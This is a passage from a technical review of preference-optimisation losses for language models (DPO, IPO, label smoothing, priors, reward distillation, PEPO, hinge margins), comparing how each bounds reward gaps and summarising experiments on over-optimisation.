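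Borda counts can also depend on irrelevant alternatives. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins with a Borda score of 7, against 6 for blue and 2 for green. Without green, blue would win, because three of the five people prefer it to red. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, IPO would favour red by about 2 to 1 with all three colours in the data, but blue by 2.7 to 1 without green. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options among the known weaknesses of Borda.

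Switching back to DPO would not avoid these reversals, because the Bradley–Terry model orders responses by their Borda scores when raters rank every response. IPO changes the gaps between the responses' rewards and keeps them finite when a response never loses.

Holliday and colleagues also check whether these methods behave as expected when a new rater ranks a response first, which should not lower that response's probability. A Borda rule with a fixed η meets this expectation, but DPO does not. In one case based on real rankings, adding such a rater cut the response's probability under DPO from 0.87 to 0.27.

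Ordinary IPO can fail the same test, because its η shrinks as raters join. Suppose the reference policy splits nearly all its probability evenly between x and z, and β = 1. If one rater ranks x above y above z, IPO gives x a probability of 0.66. If a second rater ranks x above z above y, the average lead of x over z falls from two places to one and a half, and the probability of x drops to 0.62.

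Holliday and colleagues propose a variant, Borda-IPO, that keeps η fixed, so ten unanimous raters produce a gap ten times as large as one rater does. The gap then reflects the amount of evidence, but it no longer has a single limit that holds for every number of raters.

### Which alternatives raters see

Since IPO's reward is a win rate, it depends on μ. In the colour example, blue beats every other colour by a majority, but IPO ranks blue above red only if green makes up less than a fifth of the alternatives.

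Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed μ guarantees that IPO will put a response first whenever it beats every other response by a majority. They also construct consistent preferences for which a suitable choice of μ can put the best response in any position except last. But whenever such a majority winner exists, some μ puts it first. The μ they construct to show this gives more weight to responses that people prefer, which is plausible for data from a good model.

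The order does not depend on μ if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that when i ranks above j and j above k, people prefer i to k at least as strongly as they prefer i to j or j to k. Bradley–Terry preferences meet this condition, and so does any unanimous order. But the size of the reward gaps still depends on μ. In a strict unanimous order, the gap between neighbours is half their combined probability under μ.

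The table applies this to three answers, one correct, one with a typo and one dangerous.

| Share of μ (correct, typo, dangerous) | Correct over typo | Typo over dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The second row is probably the most realistic, because a decent language model rarely writes dangerous answers. In that row, a typo lowers the reward almost twice as much as going from a typo to a dangerous answer does, because beating an alternative that rarely appears adds little to an answer's reward.

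All these results assume that the two responses in each pair come independently from μ. If raters instead compare each response only with the next one in the order, every target can be met, and neighbours are exactly 0.5 apart. With 11 responses, the gap between the best and the worst is 5, which is finite but above the limit of 1.

### Ratios and missing responses

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that the IPO loss, like the DPO loss, controls only the ratio between two probabilities, so the best policy may not be unique.

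Azar and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. They prove that the optimum is unique if μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses, and then show what happens otherwise. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over three responses, but μ produces only the first two. If people always prefer the first to the second and β = 1, the loss is minimized whenever the first is 1.65 times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33 minimize it, and so do 0.006, 0.004 and 0.99.

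A developer can draw the training pairs from the reference policy, so that the responses in the pairs match those the policy can give. This would solve the problem if labels were unlimited, but in a real data set most of the responses a language model could give never appear in any comparison.

### Online IPO and Nash learning

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, replace the fixed μ with the policy that is being trained. In this online version, the model keeps generating new pairs, and a separate preference model labels them. Training can settle only at a policy that satisfies

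π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(p(y over π)/β),

where p(y over π) is the win rate of y against the policy's own responses.

This policy is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two language models. Each model's payoff is its win rate against the other, minus its own KL penalty and plus its opponent's. At the equilibrium, neither model can increase its payoff by changing only its own policy. Nash learning from human feedback is an earlier method for finding the same equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that an average step of online IPO equals a step of self-play in this game.

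At the equilibrium, μ is no longer arbitrary, because the alternatives are the responses the model itself would give. A related method, IPO-MD, draws its pairs from a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy.

None of this changes the gap for an isolated pair with unanimous labels, because with only two responses the difference in win rates is 1/2 whatever their shares of μ. With three responses, online training can make the result worse. An example is the earlier case of the correct, misspelt and dangerous answers, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1.

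| Source of alternatives | Correct | Typo | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| The policy itself | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

Online IPO makes the answer with the typo and the dangerous answer almost equally unlikely. Nearly all the alternatives are now correct answers, which beat both flawed answers every time, so the two flawed answers have almost the same win rate. The dangerous answer would stay rare if the reference policy already made it rare, but the preference data would add very little to the difference between the two answers' probabilities.

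Holliday and colleagues show that when the equilibrium is treated as a voting rule, moving a response up in one rater's ranking can lower the response's probability. If raters give complete rankings, this can happen whenever β is below 1/8. In one case with real rankings and β = 0.01, the response's probability fell from 0.59 to 0.45.

Training may not reach the equilibrium. Developers often train in rounds, collecting labels on the latest policy's responses and then fitting a new policy to them. Chen and colleagues analyse this process, assuming each round solves the IPO problem completely. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.9. With a fixed uniform reference policy, the equilibrium gives them equal probabilities. But if β is below about 0.23 and all the pairs come from the latest policy, any small departure from equal probabilities turns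 into lasting oscillation. Above about 0.35, their theorem guarantees convergence. Mixing in pairs from a fixed source lowers both thresholds.

Some developers also replace the reference policy with the latest model after each round, which can bring back the infinite gap. For two responses with unanimous labels, every round adds 1/(2β) to the log-ratio gap, measured from the original reference policy. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the winner has a probability of 0.62 after one round and 0.993 after ten. Chen and colleagues prove that under strict, strongly transitive preferences, the policy ends up with all its probability on the top response. IPO keeps the gap finite within each round, but keeping it finite over many rounds requires a reference policy that stays at least partly fixed.

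## Other ways to keep the gap finite

IPO avoids the infinite gap by replacing log-odds with probabilities. Other methods keep the Bradley–Terry model, or most of it, and add an assumption that limits the reward gap. This section compares them on a single pair of responses with ten labels, all for y. For this pair, the ordinary Bradley–Terry estimate of Δ is infinite, and IPO gives 0.50.

### Priors and added comparisons

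A prior is a probability distribution that describes which gaps seem plausible before anyone looks at the labels. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior's density and maximising the product gives the most probable gap. With a standard normal prior, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the quantity to maximise is

10 log σ(Δ) − Δ²/2.

The slope is zero when 10(1 − σ(Δ)) = Δ, at Δ ≈ 1.63. The labels' contribution to the slope is always positive but shrinks as the gap grows, while the prior's opposing contribution grows in proportion to the gap.

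This prior is a strong assumption. It puts about 95% of gaps between −2 and 2, which makes choice probabilities above 0.88 or below 0.12 rare. That may suit comparisons of style, but it hardly suits a choice between sound medical advice and advice that could kill someone. The estimate also depends on whether the prior is on the gap or on each response's reward. A standard normal prior on each reward gives the gap a variance of 2 and raises the estimate to 2.13.

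One can also add imaginary comparisons. If each response gets a extra wins over the other, n unanimous labels give

Δ = log((n + a)/a).

For ten labels, one added win on each side gives log 11, or 2.40, and half an added win gives log 21, or 3.04.

Added wins also act as priors. Adding one win to each side multiplies the likelihood by σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which is the density of Δ when every choice probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. Adding half a win to each side comes from a correction that the statistician David Firth published in 1993 to reduce the bias of maximum-likelihood estimates in small samples. Firth multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the labels can be expected to determine the parameter. For a single pair, the Fisher information is nσ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), so multiplying by its square root adds half a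 win to each side. When comparisons link several responses, the added amounts vary from pair to pair.

| Unanimous labels | Standard normal prior | Half a win each | One win each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 3.04 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 5.30 | 4.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.25 | 7.60 | 6.91 |

All three estimates rise without limit as labels accumulate, so unlike IPO, they distinguish strong evidence from weak. With one win added to each side, a hundred labels with one dissenter give a larger gap (3.91) than ten unanimous labels (2.40), which reverses the order of the ordinary estimates.

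When a prompt has many responses, an analyst can add an artificial response that wins once and loses once against each real one. Ford's condition then always holds, because a chain of wins leads from any response to any other through the artificial one. In the ten-label example, this method gives a reward gap of 2.76.

Training code often averages the loss over comparisons instead of adding it up. A squared penalty of fixed strength then gives the same gap for one label as for a thousand unanimous ones, because the average loss doesn't depend on how many there are. To make the penalty act like a prior, a developer has to weaken it as the data set grows.

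### Label smoothing and soft labels

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, supposes that a fraction ε of labels is wrong and divides each label between the two outcomes. For a label that favours y, the loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

With label smoothing ε, the loss for a unanimous pair has slope σ(Δ) − (1 − ε) in the reward gap Δ, so it is lowest at Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1, that gap is log 9, or 2.20, however many labels the pair has. Smoothing also shrinks the estimated gap when the labels are mixed. With the same ε, the estimate falls from 2.20 to 1.52 when nine of ten labels agree, and from 4.60 to 2.11 when 99 of a hundred agree.

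When every label has its own fixed target, adding a label that favours a over c can shrink the reward gap between them. Fisch and colleagues describe this effect for IPO. If the existing labels favour a over b and b over c, the new label shrinks the gap between a and c from 1 to 2/3. Label smoothing has the same flaw, and with ε = 0.1 the new label shrinks the gap from 4.39 to 3.27.

Soft labels replace the constant ε with a separate probability for each pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes two sources for these probabilities: the share of raters who chose a response, or a model's estimate. The share of raters does not keep the gap finite when preferences are unanimous. If all ten raters chose y, the share is 1, the loss is the ordinary one, and the gap is infinite. A model's estimate does give a finite gap, such as 2.94 for a probability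 of 0.95, but the size of that gap reflects the model's confidence. The paper's experiments used estimates from PaLM 2-L, a Google language model.

The paper's own method keeps these soft labels but uses them differently. If p̂ is the estimated probability that people prefer y, the loss is

−log σ((2p̂ − 1)Δ).

The factor 2p̂ − 1 makes the gradient small for nearly even pairs, which seems sensible. But it only rescales the gap inside σ, so for any p̂ above 0.5 a larger gap always lowers the loss. Gradient flow on a single pair, starting from zero, gives these gaps:

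| Training time t | p̂ = 0.55 | p̂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 7.4 |

Early in training, the near-tie has a smaller gap than the clear preference. Later its gap is almost three times that of the clear preference, because the loss flattens out only when the rescaled gap is large. With geometric averaging, the gaps therefore follow the soft labels only if training is short, whereas with conservative DPO and soft labels, the gap stops growing at the log-odds of p̂.

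The same paper argues that stopping there can be a disadvantage. It tested the methods on an artificial problem with 100 actions, whose reward rises steadily from the first to the last. The training data clustered around the 20th and 70th actions. Conservative DPO fitted the preferences accurately, but its most probable action lay in the low-reward cluster, where the data were densest. DPO and geometric averaging moved the peak to a high-reward region. This concern is valid for models that always output their most probable answer. However, the experiment fixed β, the strength of the KL penalty, at 1. With a smaller β, an accurate finite gap would also have moved the peak.

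### Modelling raters' mistakes

Label smoothing looks like a model of mistakes, but an actual model of mistakes leaves the gap infinite. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers uniformly at random. Their reasoning was that people make errors at a constant rate, even when the difference in reward is extreme. The probability of a label for y is then

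q(Δ) = 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05,

which always lies between 0.05 and 0.95.

For ten unanimous labels, the log-likelihood is 10 log q(Δ), which always increases with Δ, so no finite gap maximises it. The only difference from the ordinary model is that the probability of the ten labels approaches 0.60 instead of 1.

If 99 of 100 labels favor y, the log-likelihood is 99 log q + log(1 − q), which increases until q reaches 0.99. Since q cannot exceed 0.95, a larger gap always fits better, and the estimate is infinite despite the dissenting label. Under the model, a dissenting label at a large gap is most likely a random answer. The estimate is finite only when the share p of labels for y is between 0.05 and 0.95, and it then satisfies σ(Δ) = (p − 0.05)/0.9.

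A rater who answers at random 10% of the time gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, so the natural comparison is label smoothing with ε = 0.05.

| Labels for y | Bradley–Terry | Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 1.82 | 2.83 |
| 94 of 100 | 2.75 | 2.15 | 4.49 |
| 99 of 100 | 4.60 | 2.77 | infinite |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 2.94 | infinite |

An error model raises the estimated gap, because if some labels are wrong, the true preference must be more lopsided than the recorded share. Label smoothing with the same error rate lowers the estimate, because it fits the labels as if more of them had gone the other way.

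The exact log-likelihood of a label for y is the logarithm of an average, log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)], which levels off at log(1 − ε) as Δ grows. Smoothing instead averages the logarithms, giving (1 − ε) log σ(Δ) + ε log σ(−Δ), whose second term falls without limit. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the conservative loss as an upper bound on the exact one.

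Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) take a third route and correct the DPO loss so that wrong labels cancel out on average. Write L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ). For a recorded label that favours y, their loss is

[(1 − ε)L(Δ) − εL(−Δ)]/(1 − 2ε).

To check the correction, suppose the right label favours y. With probability 1 − ε, the recorded label is right and contributes this expression. With probability ε, it is reversed and contributes the same expression with Δ and −Δ swapped. In the average, the L(−Δ) terms cancel, and L(Δ) has coefficient ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

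On unanimous labels, the corrected loss has no lower bound. As Δ grows, L(Δ) approaches zero, but L(−Δ) grows like Δ and is subtracted. With ε = 0.05, the loss approaches −Δ/18. Its steepness approaches 1/18, while that of the ordinary DPO loss approaches zero, so under gradient flow the gap grows in proportion to training time. At t = 1,000 it is about 58, compared with 6.9 for DPO.

The correction makes sense when a policy treats many similar pairs alike, because wrong labels on some pairs offset the adjustment on the others. An isolated unanimous pair has no wrong labels to offset the adjustment. When the share of labels for y is between ε and 1 − ε, the corrected loss has the same optimum as the error model. For example, both have an optimum of 2.83 when nine labels out of ten favor y.

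Luo and colleagues replace the single error rate with a reliability weight for each comparison. A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, 0.5 removes its effect and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 whenever the model ranks the pair the same way as the label, so training on a unanimous pair that the model ranks correctly is the same as in DPO. The weight can fall to 0 when the model strongly favors the response that the label rejects. A single dissenting label could then be reversed to match the majority, which would remove the only thing keeping the gap finite.

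Luo and colleagues work out how often that would be a mistake, assuming that the true gap is known and that sound and reversed labels are equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate for one label is 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), which is 10% at a gap of 2.20 and 1% at 4.60. Their method does appear to help with reversed labels, which are a different problem from an unlimited gap. Its win rate did not fall when they flipped between 10% and 30% of the labels in a fine-tuning experiment.

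### Targets from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues' distillation method limits the policy directly. It first trains an ordinary reward model r, then fits the policy by minimising

(r(y) − r(y′) − βh)²

over pairs of responses, where h is again the log-ratio gap. Since a reward model outputs ordinary finite numbers, the target is finite for every pair. If the reward model gives the ten-label pair a gap of 5, the policy aims for a log-ratio gap of 5/β.

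Once the reward model exists, a developer can apply this loss to any number of unlabelled pairs. Distillation also needs little more computation than DPO, because the developer can compute all the rewards in advance. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every response the reference policy can give, the best policy under this loss is exactly the RLHF optimum for r. In principle, this determines how much probability goes to responses nobody compared, which DPO does not. In their experiments, though, they reused the preference pairs.

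The reward model may be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues add a form of pessimism. They consider a set of plausible reward models and look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the reference policy, after subtracting the usual KL penalty. Among the policies that are optimal for a single reward model in the set, the solution is the one with the smallest forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which swaps the two policies in the usual penalty.

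In practice, one can add γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the loss for distillation or for DPO itself, where γ sets the term's weight. Even with a single reward model, this term makes the method pessimistic about all rewards that fit nearly as well. Such pessimism is a natural response to unanimous labels, which provide little evidence for one large gap over another.

The order of the policies in the KL divergence matters when a probability goes to zero. Suppose the reference policy gives y and y′ a probability of one half each, and training drives the probability of y′ to zero. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), rises only to log 2, or about 0.69. The forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), goes to infinity because it averages over the reference policy's answers, and half of those are y′, which the new policy would never give.

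For this pair and β = 1, the forward penalty equals

−(γ/2) log σ(Δ) − (γ/2) log σ(−Δ),

apart from a constant. That has the same form as added comparisons. If DPO averages its loss over labels, the penalty adds γ/2 of a win to each side for every recorded label, and the gap settles at log(1 + 2/γ). With γ = 0.1 it is 3.04, the same as with Firth's correction for ten labels, but here it does not change with the number of labels.

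Fisch and colleagues derive a similar result for any β by counting only responses in the preference data and holding the chosen response's probability fixed. DPO then pushes the rejected response's log-probability down with strength βσ(−Δ), while the penalty pushes it up with strength β/α. A larger α means a weaker penalty. The two balance when the gap Δ equals log(α − 1), which is 2.20 for α = 10. For α between 1 and 2 the gap is negative, so a penalty that strong would make the policy shift towards the response that everyone rejected.

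### The summarisation experiment

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They first trained a reward model on human preferences. This "oracle" relabelled every pair and later scored the finished policies. It preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs, where "longer" means having at least 10% more tokens. They then drew training sets of 30,000 relabelled pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. A method that learned a false preference for short summaries would therefore score badly with the oracle.

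All policies and reward models started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model. The comparison included DPO, IPO, DPO with the forward penalty, distillation with and without that penalty, and an ensemble. The ensemble used five reward models, each trained on a subset of the data in which longer summaries won a different share of the comparisons.

When the longer summary won at most half the time, every method with distillation beat both DPO and IPO, with p-values below 0.01, and the ensemble was generally the best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, plain distillation did best and again significantly beat DPO and IPO.

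The results give little reason to attribute distillation's advantage to the finite gap itself. IPO and DPO with the forward penalty both have finite optima, but IPO performed worse than distillation, and the forward penalty did not improve on the distillation methods. Fisch and colleagues conclude that the distillation loss matters in its own right. A reward model that learns from the text may generalise better than the policy's implicit reward.

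The ensemble also had an advantage that a developer would rarely have, because the experimenters built its members around a bias they had introduced themselves. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy usually matched the reward models trained on data favouring long ones. An ensemble made from checkpoints of a single reward model brought no improvement.

Without an artificial bias, the differences were small. On a data set of helpful conversations, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble beat the fine-tuned starting model 65.8% of the time, and DPO did so 64.2% of the time. Compared directly with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%, while plain distillation won as often as it lost (48.2%).

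### Pessimistic ensembles without a reward model

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies an ensemble directly to DPO. The method, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one policy on each. It then combines the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them assigns to each response and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

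Each policy minimises −log σ(βh + λ), where the shift λ lowers the gap needed to fit the labels. In the theory, λ depends on the pair. If k of n labels favour y, λ should make the fitted gap equal to the log-odds of k/(n + 2), as though y had lost two more comparisons. If all ten of ten labels favoured y, the gap would be log 5, or 1.61. If y had won its only comparison, the gap would be log(1/2), or −0.69, so the policy would slightly disfavour y.

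The formula for λ breaks down on unanimous pairs because it subtracts the log-odds of k/(n + 2) from the log-odds of k/n, which are infinite when k = n. With any finite λ, a larger gap still always lowers the loss. In the theory, a separate restriction keeps the gap finite by limiting the implicit reward gap to 2R_max, where R_max is the largest reward that the analysis allows. A unanimous pair with a finite shift would end up exactly at that limit. The number of labels that the guarantee requires grows roughly like e^R_max.

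In the experiments, λ is 0.1 for every pair. A single policy with λ = 0 is ordinary DPO, which has no such limit. Barla and colleagues regard the minimum over policies as the main source of pessimism. But it cannot undo an infinite gap, because the minimum is zero if any policy gives y′ a probability of zero.

The minimum is more useful against probability that drifts to responses nobody compared. Suppose one policy gives y, y′ and an unseen response c probabilities of 0.3, 0 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.9, 0 and 0.1. Averaging the two policies gives c a probability of 0.4. Taking the minimum for each response and rescaling gives c 0.25, because only one policy had moved much probability there.

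Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback with PEPO and DPO, then used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to compare their answers with those of the starting model. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off once the ensemble had two or three members. At their best epochs, the Llama model trained with PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons and Mistral-7B trained with PEPO won 87.2%. The better of two other pessimistic methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%.

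The experiments used ensembles of two to four policies, far fewer than the guarantee requires. For one prompt with two responses and 95% confidence, the formula gives 16 policies, more than the ten labels in the example. The practical version also does nothing to limit the gap on a unanimous pair, so the gain probably comes from keeping only what the policies agree on.

### Margins and caps

A simpler way to stop the gap from growing is to use a loss that becomes flat once the gap Δ is large enough. The hinge loss for a label that favours y is max(0, m − Δ), where m is a margin the developer chooses. This loss is zero for every gap of at least m, so minimising it on the ten labels does not determine a single gap. Gradient descent with small steps, starting from a gap of zero, stops at about m.

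With the hinge loss, the gap also doesn't depend on the size of the majority. While the gap is between −m and m, every label contributes a gradient of the same size, and only its sign depends on which response was chosen. The gap therefore goes to m whenever y has more than half the labels, whether that is six out of ten or nine out of ten.

The margin in SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, does not cap the gap. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token and subtracts the margin from the difference in scores inside log σ. This only shifts the loss curve. A table of DPO variants in Kruzhilov's paper shows that the slope of this loss never reaches zero, so when labels are unanimous, a larger gap always lowers the loss.

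Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, turn SimPO's margin into a target. Let A and A′ be the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. Their method measures the separation as

(A − A′)/|A + A′|,

which always lies between −1 and 1, and squares the shortfall from a target ξ. Beyond ξ, the slope is close to zero. To set ξ, they calculate the separation of every training pair under the starting model and take a high percentile. In four data sets this gave values from 0.28 to 0.9.

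The bound on the separation does not limit the ordinary gap in log-probability. For two responses of 100 tokens each, if A = −0.5 and A′ = −1, the separation is 0.33 and the log-probabilities differ by 50. If A = −5 and A′ = −10, the separation is still 0.33, but the difference is 500. The policy can meet the target while both responses become extremely unlikely.

ξ-DPO scored well on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers and the win rate is adjusted for length. Across four training set-ups, it beat IPO by 11 to 17 percentage points. But it beat SimPO, which has no finite optimum on unanimous labels, by only 2 to 3 points, so a finite target explains little of its lead over IPO.

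An ablation suggests that how the loss treats pairs beyond the target matters more. When Fan and colleagues removed the flat part of the loss, so that training pulled these pairs back as IPO does, the adjusted win rate in one set-up fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% of the model before training. With a loss that was completely flat beyond ξ, the win rate was 57.2%. If this holds more widely, training for a minimum gap is safer than training for an exact one.

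### Where the number comes from

Most methods that give the ten-label pair a finite gap use a constant that the raters did not supply. The table shows how the gap changes with that constant when the labels stay the same.

| Method | Constant | Gap | Other constant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior | standard deviation 1 | 1.63 | standard deviation 10 | 5.25 |
| Added wins on each side | 1 | 2.40 | 0.1 | 4.62 |
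| Label smoothing | ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | ε = 0.01 | 4.60 |
| Forward KL penalty, β = 1 | γ = 0.1 | 3.04 | γ = 0.01 | 5.30 |
| Hinge loss | m = 1 | 1 | m = 5 | 5 |

The labels determine the direction of the gap, and with a prior or added wins, the gap grows as unanimous labels accumulate. But ten unanimous labels are compatible with every number in the table from about 2 upwards, so the analyst chooses among those numbers.

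An analyst can estimate the constant from data, for instance the spread of the prior from pairs with mixed labels, or ε from repeated labels. This would make the typical gap more realistic, but the typo and the lethal medical advice would still get the same gap, because all ten labels agree for each pair and both pairs share the same constant.

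## What happens when language models are trained

The practical questions are whether a language model's answers get worse as DPO widens its reward gaps, and whether IPO's finite target prevents this. A model can fit every training label and still write good answers, so researchers use a separate term, over-optimisation, for when the loss keeps improving but the answers get worse. Barla and colleagues describe this as a known problem of DPO that can leave a model worse than it was before preference training.

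### Three losses on Reddit summaries

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues ran what was then the main controlled study. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a hinge loss with a margin of 1. They tried seven values of β for each model and loss. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the data set, after one epoch and at four intermediate checkpoints.

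With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. Most of the largest models trained with a weak penalty produced their best summaries within the first quarter of the epoch. After that, the KL divergence kept growing while the win rate dropped.

The curve resembles one that other researchers found for RLHF with a separate reward model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the win rate roughly follows d(a − b log d), which peaks where log d = a/b − 1. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data show that the win rate rises and then falls but don't establish the exact shape of the curve.

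IPO did better than the other two, as Azar and colleagues' criticism of DPO would suggest. At the same β it generally ended with a lower KL divergence, and it over-optimised less. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The smaller decline is stronger evidence than the lower divergence. The divergence result is fairly weak evidence because the same β has different effects in the two losses, and a developer could also reduce DPO's divergence by raising β.

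But infinite gaps cannot fully explain over-optimisation. In the first quarter of an epoch, a model sees each pair at most once, so it cannot have pushed the same gap up repeatedly. SLiC's loss is flat once a pair's gap exceeds 1, yet SLiC performed much like DPO. β also clearly affected how far the DPO policies moved, so the penalty was still working. The smallest models over-optimised the most, almost from the start, although a larger network can more easily separate all the comparisons.

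IPO's finite target can also be very large. In Rafailov and colleagues' version of the loss, the target for the log-ratio gap h is 1/β, so with β = 0.01, training pushes the policy to multiply the odds between two responses by e^100. The policy can degrade badly long before it reaches that target.

Rafailov and colleagues blame probability drifting to responses outside the data, which the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses all allow. They tested this on a toy problem with a single recorded preference between two sequences, using a small recurrent network as the policy. Training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

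The implicit reward correlated much more strongly with summary length in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, which suggests that weaker models rely more on simple features. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the win rate still fell at high divergence.

Developers cannot easily spot the decline from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

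### A model that fitted every label

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, describe a model that overfitted heavily without any visible harm. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues, then trained it with DPO (β = 0.1) on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring response with a random one of the other three.

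Tunstall and colleagues trained a model with DPO, and after one epoch it ranked every training pair correctly. Larger reward gaps would still have lowered the loss, and they used no weight decay to limit the gaps. But performance on two chat benchmarks did not get worse, and their best model had trained for two more epochs. It scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, while Llama 2 Chat 70B, which is ten times larger, scored 6.86.

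The training schedule kept the gaps finite. Three epochs in batches of 32 pairs take about 6,000 steps. The step size rose to 0.0000005 and then fell steadily to zero. Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the step size at each step, so a weight could move by only about 0.0015 over the whole run. Such small changes across billions of weights can still produce large gaps, but the run ended before they did noticeable damage.

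The benchmarks might have missed some of the damage. GPT-4 supplied the training labels and also judged the answers, so if it overrates some quality, the trained model would learn that quality and score well for it. Tunstall and colleagues did not consider safety. They found that longer DPO training did make the model worse if the earlier fine-tuning had lasted more than one epoch.

The Zephyr and Pythia results are compatible. Rafailov and colleagues saw the sharpest declines with weak penalties, while Tunstall and colleagues report results for a single moderate β on a different task. Together, the results suggest that separable data, the condition for an infinite gap, do not always cause harm within a few epochs, and that harm can have other causes.

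### DPO and IPO after tuning

IPO does not regularly beat DPO in direct comparisons, though it should if the infinite gap were a serious practical problem. *ConfPO* (2025) summarises the results on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where SimPO clearly improved on DPO but many other variants, including IPO, showed no consistent advantage.

Such comparisons depend heavily on how thoroughly each method is tuned. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) started eight methods from the same models and tried at least six values of β for each, and several step sizes for most. On Reddit summaries with Llama 3.2 3B, DPO won 91.2% of comparisons and IPO 91.4%. That difference is smaller than the sampling error, which is more than a percentage point with 500 test posts. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, DPO scored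 19.0% and IPO 19.1%, up from 2.6% before preference training.

IPO scored best in only one comparison, on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral 7B, where its length-adjusted score was 24.5%. But SimPO, which has no finite optimum on unanimous labels, scored best on Arena-Hard with the same model. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that most of the advantages previously claimed for alternatives to DPO disappear after tuning.

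The settings they selected help explain why DPO and IPO perform so similarly. Their IPO loss has the usual target for h, 1/(2β).

| Training data and model | Best β for DPO | Best β for IPO | IPO's target for h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 0.005 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | 0.001 | 500 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 0.001 | 500 |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 0.001 | 500 |

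A log-ratio gap of 500 is more than three times the largest average in Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs, which was 152. If gaps on UltraFeedback are of a similar size to those in the HelpSteer3 runs, most pairs never get near IPO's target, and the loss pushes their gaps wider throughout training.

Until then, the two losses push in much the same way. The strength of DPO's push on a pair, relative to the start of training, is 2σ(−βh). For IPO it is 1 − 2βh. With the settings for Llama 3.1 8B, this gives:

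| Log-ratio gap h | DPO, β = 0.003 | IPO, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 250 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | −1 |

The losses differ substantially only when the gap between responses reaches several hundred, where IPO stops widening the gap and then starts to narrow it. Tuning thus seems to have selected settings under which IPO's main theoretical advantage has little effect. A developer who wanted to stay close to the reference policy would use a larger β, which would make IPO's finite target matter more.

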